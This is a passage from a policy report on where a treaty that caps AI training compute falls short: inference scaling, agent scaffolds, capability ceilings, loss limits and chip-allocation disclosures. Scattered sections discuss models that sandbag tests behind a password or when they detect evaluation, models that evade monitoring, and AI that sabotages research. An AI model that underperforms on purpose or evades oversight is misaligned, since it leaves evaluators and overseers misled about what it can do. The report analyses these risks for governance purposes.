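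Defining a single task is much harder. A user who needs approval for 100 million tokens could avoid it by sending 1,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each from several accounts. Honest users also have large tasks, and an agent writing a large program may use as many tokens as one looking for a way into a bank's computer systems. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models use more computation partly because they now complete larger tasks. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, so a fixed limit would soon require approval for a lot of ordinary work.

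Goemans and colleagues doubt that computation alone will reveal dangerous uses. They think a spike in inference would be more useful alongside other evidence, such as an automated warning about the content of the requests, and that a verified customer with a legitimate purpose could explain the spike. A large budget should therefore probably prompt questions rather than count as a violation. These checks would not affect people who run an open-weight model on their own chips.

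Testing models at large budgets looks more practical. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a customer can request per call and that evaluators test for dangerous abilities at that level. An agent can make hundreds of calls on one task, so the parties should set the test budget for the whole task. Users of open-weight models choose their own budgets, so the declaration means little for those models, and evaluators would have to estimate what a determined group could afford.

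Such tests take little computation compared with training. Running the imaginary model on 100 tasks, with five attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt, takes 10²² FLOP, or about $13,000 in chip rental. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets rather than a single score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, evaluators haven't found the model's limit and shouldn't certify the model as safe.

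### Why MIRI wants to act before dangerous models exist

Because the MIRI draft allows people to run existing models, Scher and colleagues accept the risk that extra inference will make these models more capable. They mention OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that powerful AI may come to depend less on large training runs.

If nobody has yet trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, preventing dangerous training runs is enough, and people can use existing models as they like. Once such a model exists, stopping further training no longer removes the danger, because anyone with a copy can run it. The parties would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures.

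An inspector of a large training run examines a developer's code and data for a single project that lasts weeks or months. Inspecting inference would mean monitoring an enormous number of separate requests, many about people's health, legal problems or business secrets. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with privacy-protecting techniques.

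The technology for governing inference is also weakest against highly capable states, the most important parties to a treaty. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference, such as counting tokens, limiting the rate of requests and restricting what agents may do. Fifteen use technology that companies already sell, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. If the model's parameters were public, even cooperative states would have to monitor clusters far smaller than 16 H100s, and possibly home computers.

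The case for leaving inference unrestricted is therefore strong only while existing models remain safe at any inference budget someone might realistically use. That may not last long. The UK institute's tests included Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Completing a simulated attack is not the same as causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic can control who uses the model because it keeps the parameters private, but nobody can control who uses an open-weight model. Before the parties promise to leave inference unrestricted, they should test the strongest open-weight models with budgets of at least 100 million tokens per task.

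## Agent software and tools built around a model

An agent scaffold controls what text a model receives and what happens to the text it writes. A better scaffold can make the whole system much more capable, and limits on training do not apply to scaffolds.

### What each part does

Suppose a company asks an AI to find out why its website has become slow. On its own, the model can only list common causes. A scaffold, which is the software built around the model, can add five things.

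- *Tools.* The scaffold explains to the model, in plain text, how to write a command for the company's server. When the model writes one, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model can now measure how long each page takes to load.
- *Memory.* A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of the job gets too long, the scaffold either drops the oldest part or has the model write a summary to replace it, which engineers call compaction. It can also save notes in a file for next week.
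- *Planning.* The scaffold asks for a list of steps before the model does anything, and shows it the list again after each step.
- *Checking.* After a repair, the scaffold measures the loading time again and sends the model back to work if nothing has improved. If software can't measure success, a second copy of the model can review the work.
- *Many copies.* One copy divides up the problem, gives the database to a second copy and the images to a third, and combines their reports.

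None of this is a training run under the MIRI draft, because only the text changes. An inspector who compared the model's parameters before and after the job would find them identical, even if the agent had saved pages of notes on how the website works.

The boundary is less clear when a developer trains a model to use its tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) discusses Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as pre-training. Such fine-tuning counts as training, but at that ratio, fine-tuning a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount a developer would have to report.

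### The gap in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts training and also research that contributes to frontier development, because better algorithms could make AIs more capable without larger training runs. But its definition of the methods used to create frontier models doesn't cover scaffolds. The definition lists architectures, training algorithms, data generation and post-training, and excludes any method that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, giving prompting as the example.

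The exclusion makes sense for ordinary users, since anyone who types a question into a chatbot is prompting it. But it also covers a laboratory that employs 500 engineers to build better agents around an existing model. The laboratory could publish its software for others to use with any open-weight model.

### Measuring the gain

The 2023 estimates mentioned at the start, that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training computation, come from Davidson and colleagues. They introduced a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with *C* FLOP performs as well with a scaffold as a model trained with *C′* FLOP performs without one, the gain is

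*C′* ÷ *C*.

Suppose a scaffold lets the imaginary model, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, match a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scaffold's gain is then 10. The table gives some of the estimates, each covering only the tests on which the technique helped.

| Technique | Gain | Extra training (share of original) | Inference per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
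| Web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agent with memory and repeated attempts (LATS) | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Trained checker that picks from 100 answers | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single one. A calculator that gives a model a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make it as useful as a model trained with 20 times more computation, because the extra training would improve almost everything else too.

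The table also mixes the benefit of the software with that of extra computation, because both techniques that needed no training used much more inference. At the exchange rates in the previous section, 80 times more inference would by itself be worth roughly 20 to 40 times more training. The agent's gain of "more than 10" is therefore no evidence that its design helped.

### One model, two setups

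ARC-AGI-3 allows a much cleaner comparison. It is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with humans. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

The foundation now reports results for two scaffolds. As ARC Prize explains in its testing policy, the standard one is minimal and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The other, the "provider adapter", uses the model company's own features for managing memory. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for both at several levels of reasoning effort:

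| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

At high effort, the adapter added 45 points and cut the cost by more than half, so extra computation can't explain the gain. Price is only a rough guide to computation, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same pattern in token counts for an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while writing a sixth as many tokens. The official scaffold had been discarding the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

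That explanation also makes the gain less impressive. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available, and its products work that way too, so some of the 45 points come from removing a handicap that ordinary users never had. For a treaty, the practical danger is much the same, because an inspector who tested GPT-6 Astra only with the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated it.

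The gap persisted in the next version. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*) and 70.3% with the standard scaffold (ARC Prize figures quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The 30-point difference probably understates the adapter's value, since no score can exceed 100%.

Third-party scaffolds can have even larger effects. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. Strands Agents reported 99.95% for the same model with its open-source software, and NVIDIA reported 100% with an agent system called AVO. Both higher scores are self-reported, and NVIDIA used only the public games, which engineers can study while they build. A scaffold that makes many attempts may also use far more computation than the official test did, so these gains of about 70 points are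 harder to attribute to the software alone than OpenAI's gain.

Some scaffolds work only on the problem they were designed for. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a scaffold built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game, The Decoder reported.

### Ten thousand agents

Many copies of a model can work together on one problem. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent.

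Dividing work among more copies of a model finishes a job sooner, but it doesn't by itself reduce the computation needed. The software still has to find parts that agents can do separately, pass on useful results and discard bad ones, and the project's success could depend on how well it does this. Knowing the number of agents and the running time isn't enough to tell how much of the result came from this coordination, from the model, or from the amount of computation.

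The quantity may be modest by the standards of training. Suppose each agent ran the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model and wrote 50 tokens per second. The team would use

10,000 × 50 × (2 × 10¹¹) = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second,

or 3.2 × 10²² FLOP in 88 hours. That takes about 250 H100s at 40% utilization and costs around $40,000. OpenAI's model is presumably larger, and agents have to read as well as write, so the real total was probably a good deal higher. But 16 H100s, which the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, could do the same hypothetical job in about two months.

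### Whether scaffolds belong in a treaty

One argument for leaving scaffolds out of the definition is that the model limits what any scaffold can achieve. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard was 1.5% at the end of June 2026, according to Karten in *Continual Harness*. By November it was above 70% without the adapter, and most of that rise must have come from better models. Davidson and colleagues also found that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough. If the parties prevent stronger models, existing models should eventually have no hidden ability left for better scaffolds to bring out.

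Nobody knows how much hidden ability models will have on the day the treaty takes effect. In July, a reasonable observer would have estimated that Opus 5 could score at most 30% on these games, but its ceiling turned out to be near 100%. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, so real work probably has less room for such jumps, but that is a guess.

The argument for including scaffolds is that they could let a frozen model do the research the treaty prohibits. An agent that can plan, run experiments and check results might discover a training method that makes a 10²³ FLOP run as good as a 10²⁵ one. It could also improve its own scaffold. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers expected a shortage of computation for experiments to slow automated research, and mentioned scaffolding as work that doesn't need large experiments. A treaty that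 restricts chips would worsen the shortage, giving people a reason to concentrate on scaffolds.

### Banning a scaffold

A ban on particular scaffolds would be very hard to enforce. Strands has published its software, and anyone with a copy can run it. A competent programmer can often rebuild a scaffold from a written description.

The ban's scope would also be hard to define. The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 45 points mostly keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long conversations, and OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT. A ban on "software that gives a model memory" would cover many AI products already on sale. A developer could get around a limit on the number of copies working together by running fewer copies for longer, such as 1,000 agents for 37 days instead of the 10,000 that OpenAI ran for under four.

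Many scaffolds consist partly of written instructions, so banning them would come close to regulating speech. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The court left room for regulation where the government has a strong enough interest. Preventing a catastrophe might qualify, but a ban that covered simple instructions such as "think step by step" would be harder to defend.

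### Testing with the best scaffold available

The parties could instead leave scaffolds legal and account for them when judging a model. Caparelli Piochi describes a model trained below the threshold that looks safe in isolation but becomes dangerous as a hacking agent once it can run code and look up newly published software flaws. To catch such a model, evaluators should test it with those tools attached.

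They also need to allow for scaffolds that don't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures below the level of ability considered dangerous. A buffer can't make up for testing with a weak scaffold, though. If the danger level on a test is 80% and evaluators use a minimal scaffold, they would need a 70-point buffer to allow for a gain like Opus 5's, and would have to reject any model that scored above 10%. If they start with the best existing scaffold, the buffer only has to cover later improvements.

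A developer that wants approval has little reason to find the scaffold that makes its model look most dangerous. Outsiders could search for it in competitions with prize money. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source solution that runs offline. A treaty body could hold similar contests for dangerous abilities, but it would have to keep the entries secret, since publishing the best hacking agent would spread an ability the treaty is meant to restrict.

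Retesting is a weak safeguard for open-weight models. When a better scaffold appears, a company that runs its own model can add restrictions or withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights have been published. The parties should therefore require a much larger safety margin before they let anyone publish a model's weights.

### Restricting AI research done by AI

The remaining option is to regulate what people do with agents, starting with the automation of AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) cites a call by scientists from several countries for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval.

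AI already seems to be speeding up this research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's work between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI assistance.

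The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have proposed a rule to slow this down. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. With a nine-month delay, researchers on 5 December 2026 could have used only models that finished training by 5 March, before any leading model could score 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

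Lifland and colleagues see three advantages in the rule. It delays the point at which a model can sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own laboratories, which gives society more time to react. The rule also matters most if AI research accelerates sharply, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object.

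The rule would need two changes before it could go into a prohibition. First, auditors should test the whole system that a laboratory plans to use, including the agent software, and limit the system's abilities as well as the model's age. The current rule covers only the model's age. Opus 5 would become available for research by April 2027 at the latest, and researchers could then run it with new agent software. Second, the treaty would need either a fixed cutoff date or a cap on the capability score of any model used for research, an alternative that Lifland and colleagues mention. A rolling delay stops working when frontier training stops, because nine months after the last new model, every existing model would be old enough to use. They think a permanent cap would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high, but an international agreement wouldn't face the same competition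 from abroad.

Enforcement depends on deciding what counts as AI research. Lifland and colleagues would have auditors review a model's activity to judge whether it was conducting or assisting such work. Designing a new training algorithm clearly counts. Fixing a bug in the program that loads the training data probably should too, while translating a researcher's email shouldn't. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

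A treaty could make these judgments easier by tying the rule to research it already restricts. It could prohibit using any model above the cap to design, run or interpret experiments on restricted training methods, and also prohibit building agents for that purpose. The ban on building agents would close the gap in the MIRI draft without affecting the company with the slow website.

Auditors can enforce this only where they can see what the agents are doing. On the same assumptions as before, 16 unmonitored H100s could run about 630 agents around the clock, though fewer in practice. Running them would leave little computation for training experiments, so the agents would be better at improving scaffolds than at finding new training methods. For groups that small, the parties would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government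 use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. The two governments could also use that dialogue to agree on what "assisting" means before either accuses the other.

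## Limits based on capability tests, training loss or the use of chips

Fine-tuning, distillation, inference scaling, agent scaffolds and better algorithms all make training computation a worse guide to what an AI can do. Kaplan expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argued in December 2026 that a developer that put no limit on its own research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run.

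The parties could instead limit what a model can do, how well it predicts text, how a company uses its chips, or what a project is for. The table gives a rough rating of each measure on the five tests of a good line.

| Measure | Tracks danger | Known in advance | Outsiders can check | Hard to game | Spares harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Loosely | Yes | Fairly well | Fairly | Mostly |
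| Capability tests | Best | No | With access to the model | Only with skilled testers | Yes |
| Pre-training loss | Only before RL | Roughly | With access to the model | No | Yes |
| Share of chips used for research | Indirectly | Yes | With auditors inside | Depends on the categories | If limited to large companies |
| Purpose | Well, if provable | Usually | Poorly | No | Yes |

### Ceilings on capability

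A capability ceiling would prohibit any AI that scores above a set limit on agreed tests. It would apply equally whether the AI gained its ability from a very large training run, distillation from a stronger model, or agent software.

A ban that describes the forbidden abilities in words can be read to cover existing AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has backed a US bill to ban "superintelligence". Reason's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A test score leaves less room for such disputes, but any single test covers only a few abilities. Drafters might prefer a combined index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

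The index uses a method called item response theory, which gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty on the same scale. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a test is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With *s* = 0.1, a test of difficulty 150 gives an expected score of 50% to a model with ability 150, 73% to one with ability 160 and 88% to one with ability 170. On a harder test, of difficulty 180, the same three models would score about 5%, 12% and 27%. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out, evaluators can then estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests.

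An index like this is useful for following trends, but it would need changes before it could serve as a legal limit. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an error range of 151.5 to 158.4. Under a ceiling of 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model was legal. If the parties required the whole range to be below the ceiling, a developer would have to aim more than 4 points below it. On Anthropic's similar scale, that is nearly the whole gain from Fable 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.1 in August.

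The scores also depend on one another, so adding new tests or models can change existing scores, and a treaty would have to freeze a particular version of the index. The most dangerous skills also need their own limits, because the index averages over many abilities and a model could become much better at hacking and slightly worse at everything else without its score changing.

#### Testing comes late

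Evaluators can't test a model until it exists, and by then someone may have copied or used it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models in 2026. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best public model. A capability limit that applied only at release would not have covered this newest model, which Anthropic was already using internally.

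The parties could require developers to test models at intervals during training and to stop well below the limit. If a model might gain 5 points between tests and each estimate might be 4 points too low, the developer would have to stop 9 points below the limit. Frequent testing allows a smaller margin but costs more and interrupts the run.

#### Models that fail on purpose

Companies normally want high test scores, but a capability ceiling gives them a reason to want low ones. A developer could train a model to give bad answers unless the prompt contained a password. A model that detects a test might also underperform even if nobody intended it to.

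Kaplan thinks a company would struggle to fake a low index score, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. That reasoning is sound for a company with customers, but much less so for a government laboratory without any. Evaluators therefore need permission to fine-tune a copy of the model before testing it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability behind a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover it. Recovery was less reliable when the examples came from a weaker source, which is a problem if the hidden ability exceeds what the evaluators can demonstrate.

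#### Worn-out tests

Tests also stop being informative as models improve. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Two models that score 90% could have very different abilities.

The forum post *We’re actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains why this matters for safety. Leading companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some upper bound, and they can't show that with a test that every model passes. The post suggests measuring AIs on problems that nobody has solved. Solving one would be convincing evidence of ability, but failing would be weak evidence for an upper bound, because the model might fail at one open problem and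 solve another of the same difficulty.

Capability tests would be easier to keep useful under a lasting ban than they are for companies whose models keep improving. If the capability limit stays fixed, evaluators need tests that work well near that limit and can ignore capabilities far above it. The tests could still become unreliable if their questions leaked into training data, because harmless models would then score too high. The parties would therefore need to keep the questions secret and have replacements ready.

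### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

Pre-training loss is available earlier than capability scores. To measure it, evaluators take text that a model has not trained on and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of

−log(probability of the actual next token).

If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% the first time and 25% the second, its losses are 0.69 and 1.39, for an average of 1.04. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, which is 2.8 here. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

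In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models this way and use the results in shared safety standards. As Kaplan explains the idea, developers would agree on a series of limits for loss and other measures. Before passing any one of them, they would first have to reach a set milestone in interpreting and monitoring how their models behave.

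Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's own models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.5 for GPT-4 to 2.1 for the unreleased model. The change looks small, but *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Pachocki links losses below 0.8 to the appearance of "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics.

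Loss has several advantages for a treaty. It summarizes broad ability in one number, stays informative after models score near the maximum on ordinary tests, and can give warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for. Developers can measure it before the RL stage begins. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which the amount of training computation does not.

Training loss is less predictable than computation. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would have taken more than two years at the old rate but takes about four months at the new one. A limit that seems distant when negotiators agree on it could therefore be close by the time parliaments ratify it.

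Comparing developers is also difficult, since each measures loss on its own data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Mowshowitz thinks tracking each company's models separately would be fine at first. Rival governments would want a common standard, so a treaty body would have to measure loss on its own secret texts, per character instead of per token.

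The proposal also leaves the most difficult parts to others. As Abu-Fadel notes, Pachocki doesn't specify the threshold, the safety milestone or who would check compliance.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan agreed that the industry needs shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit.

Training loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much as loss since early 2026.

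Kaplan's second reason is that developers could make loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They might change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls near the end of training, add a second training objective, or measure loss on text in an unfamiliar format. The model could be just as good after RL, and the developer would lose no sales because customers don't pay for low loss. An inspector could undo some of these tricks by briefly training a copy with standard settings before measuring its loss, but would have to know which tricks to look for.

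The third objection comes from Kaplan, who warns that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers toward heavier and riskier RL. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Kaplan supports the claim about risk with four models' scores on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. All four models went through post-training in the same period.

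| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule. Kaplan calls the result preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which could explain its good behaviour. There is also contrary evidence from OpenAI, which found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, making them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will improve too.

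The first objection rules out loss as the only limit. The third is much weaker against a treaty like the MIRI draft, which limits post-training separately. A developer can't get around a loss limit by switching to heavy RL if RL is limited too.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's, would test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators. Kaplan also supports waiting some days after a model finishes training before first using it in capabilities research.

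These measures suit companies that want to slow down and need to know when to do it, but they are less suitable as a prohibition because Kaplan doesn't give a number at which development must stop.

### Limits on how companies use their chips

Kaplan thinks the size of a single run has become less informative, but still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to test ideas, generate data and run RL. A rule could therefore limit the total chip time that a company spends on this work, however it divides the work into runs.

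In November 2026 two members of the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed such a rule. It begins with verified compute allocation disclosures, which work as follows:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, type of chip, time, model and data.
2. It converts the chip time to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sorts the jobs into categories using AI and human reviewers.
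3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An independent auditor checks them.

The company would then move chip time away from capabilities research. The proposal includes this example:

| Use of chips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
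| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count toward the cap, so capabilities work falls from 66% of the total to 20%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. They call the estimate rough and say the delay would probably not be enough, and they would use the year to set up something more durable.

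Limiting research time has several advantages over limiting individual runs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that if an agreement only delays large runs, researchers will keep finding better methods in the meantime. Those unused improvements could produce a sudden jump in capability once someone approves a run, and a rival could steal them. Limiting research time slows the improvements themselves. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that rules can constrain the development process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

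#### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Larsen and Dean define capabilities work as anything that makes AI more capable to any degree, including work that also makes it safer. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and running models internally to support any of these. The definition seems to cover all four routes around a training limit when a company uses its own chips to develop them. For example, it would cover generating a teacher model's output, generating a model's attempts during RL, and running agents to design a better scaffold.

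Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the category precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the permitted research to make models much more capable. That is true, but someone still has to judge what counts as "much". If a project to make a model more honest also reduces its programming mistakes, the definition puts the whole project under the cap. This could leave a company less room for safety research than Larsen and Dean intend.

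Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid this judgment in their August version. Companies would use perhaps 70% of their chips to serve customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. With a few exceptions, they would have to publish all code and output from the safety share. Competitors could then use any improvements, so a company would gain little by using that share for capabilities research, and auditors wouldn't have to decide whether each project was really about safety. This rule is easier to check, but it would spread capability advances to everyone, including developers outside the agreement.

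For the November version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026, project website edition) suggests describing about 30 of the supposedly harmless research projects in each disclosure, chosen at random in proportion to their chip time. If 10% of that chip time really went to capabilities work, and the descriptions made this obvious, the sample would reveal at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45%.

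#### Why a share of chips doesn't make a ban

A percentage cap slows research but doesn't prohibit any particular model. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 15% cap allows 150,000 chips. At 40% utilization, they deliver about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, roughly 150 times the MIRI limit for a single run. If the company doubled its chips, the permitted research would double too.

The disclosures are also too coarse to enforce a low limit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which is 0.2% of what the same company's chips could do in two weeks. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to around 6%. If that means 6% of all chip time, the error would be large enough to hide about 29 prohibited runs. Disclosures look more useful for controlling the pace of companies inside the sanctioned regime than for finding a forbidden run. A prohibition would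 at least need a fixed cap in chip-hours instead of a percentage.

### Prohibiting a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead restricts chemicals with both peaceful and military uses according to their intended purpose. Its negotiators knew that a list of forbidden chemicals would be incomplete and would also include substances that industry needs. They therefore defined chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, except those intended for permitted purposes and held in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

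The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which governments use to determine what to declare and inspectors use to determine where to look. A substance can be a chemical weapon without being on any of them. Chlorine isn't listed, because cities need it to treat water, but in 2023 the convention's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped it on the town of Douma as a weapon. Under the quantity condition, a laboratory may keep a few grams of sarin, a listed nerve agent, to test gas masks, but it couldn't justify keeping several tonnes.

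An AI agreement could copy this structure. It would prohibit general AI development by any method outside the sanctioned regime, except for permitted purposes and at a scale consistent with them. Compute thresholds would then serve the same function as the schedules. A hospital that used 10²⁵ FLOP of RL to build a system for sorting letters would have to explain the amount, whatever purpose it had declared.

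The comparison is limited because a chemical weapons programme aims to hurt people, while a company that builds a dangerous model may sincerely want a better programming assistant. If the clause required only a peaceful ultimate purpose, almost every developer would pass. It should therefore prohibit developers from aiming to match or exceed a stated level of capability outside the regime, whatever they want that capability for. Evidence of this aim could include internal plans, recruitment, test targets and the amount of computation.

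The MIRI draft has a kind of purpose clause, which presumes that any unauthorized breach of its training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft relies on a presumption because nobody could safely test for that ability, and few developers would admit to trying to build such an AI.

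Under the chemical convention, purpose can make an unlisted substance illegal, whereas under the MIRI draft, exceeding a numerical limit establishes the purpose. This makes enforcement much simpler, but it adds nothing for distillation and small fine-tuning projects, which fall below the limits. The presumption also seems to be absolute, so a university whose job ran too long because of a software error would be treated as having tried to build a machine that could destroy humanity. If the presumption were rebuttable, the university could produce its logs and plans in its defence. Most of the benefit would remain, because the burden of proof would still be on the developer.

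### Combining the measures

A layered rule could use computation as the trigger, a capability ceiling as a backstop, and a purpose clause for projects that neither covers. Lifland and colleagues already combine two measures in their domestic proposal, where the government would use capability scores to adjust how much chip time companies must devote to customers and safety.

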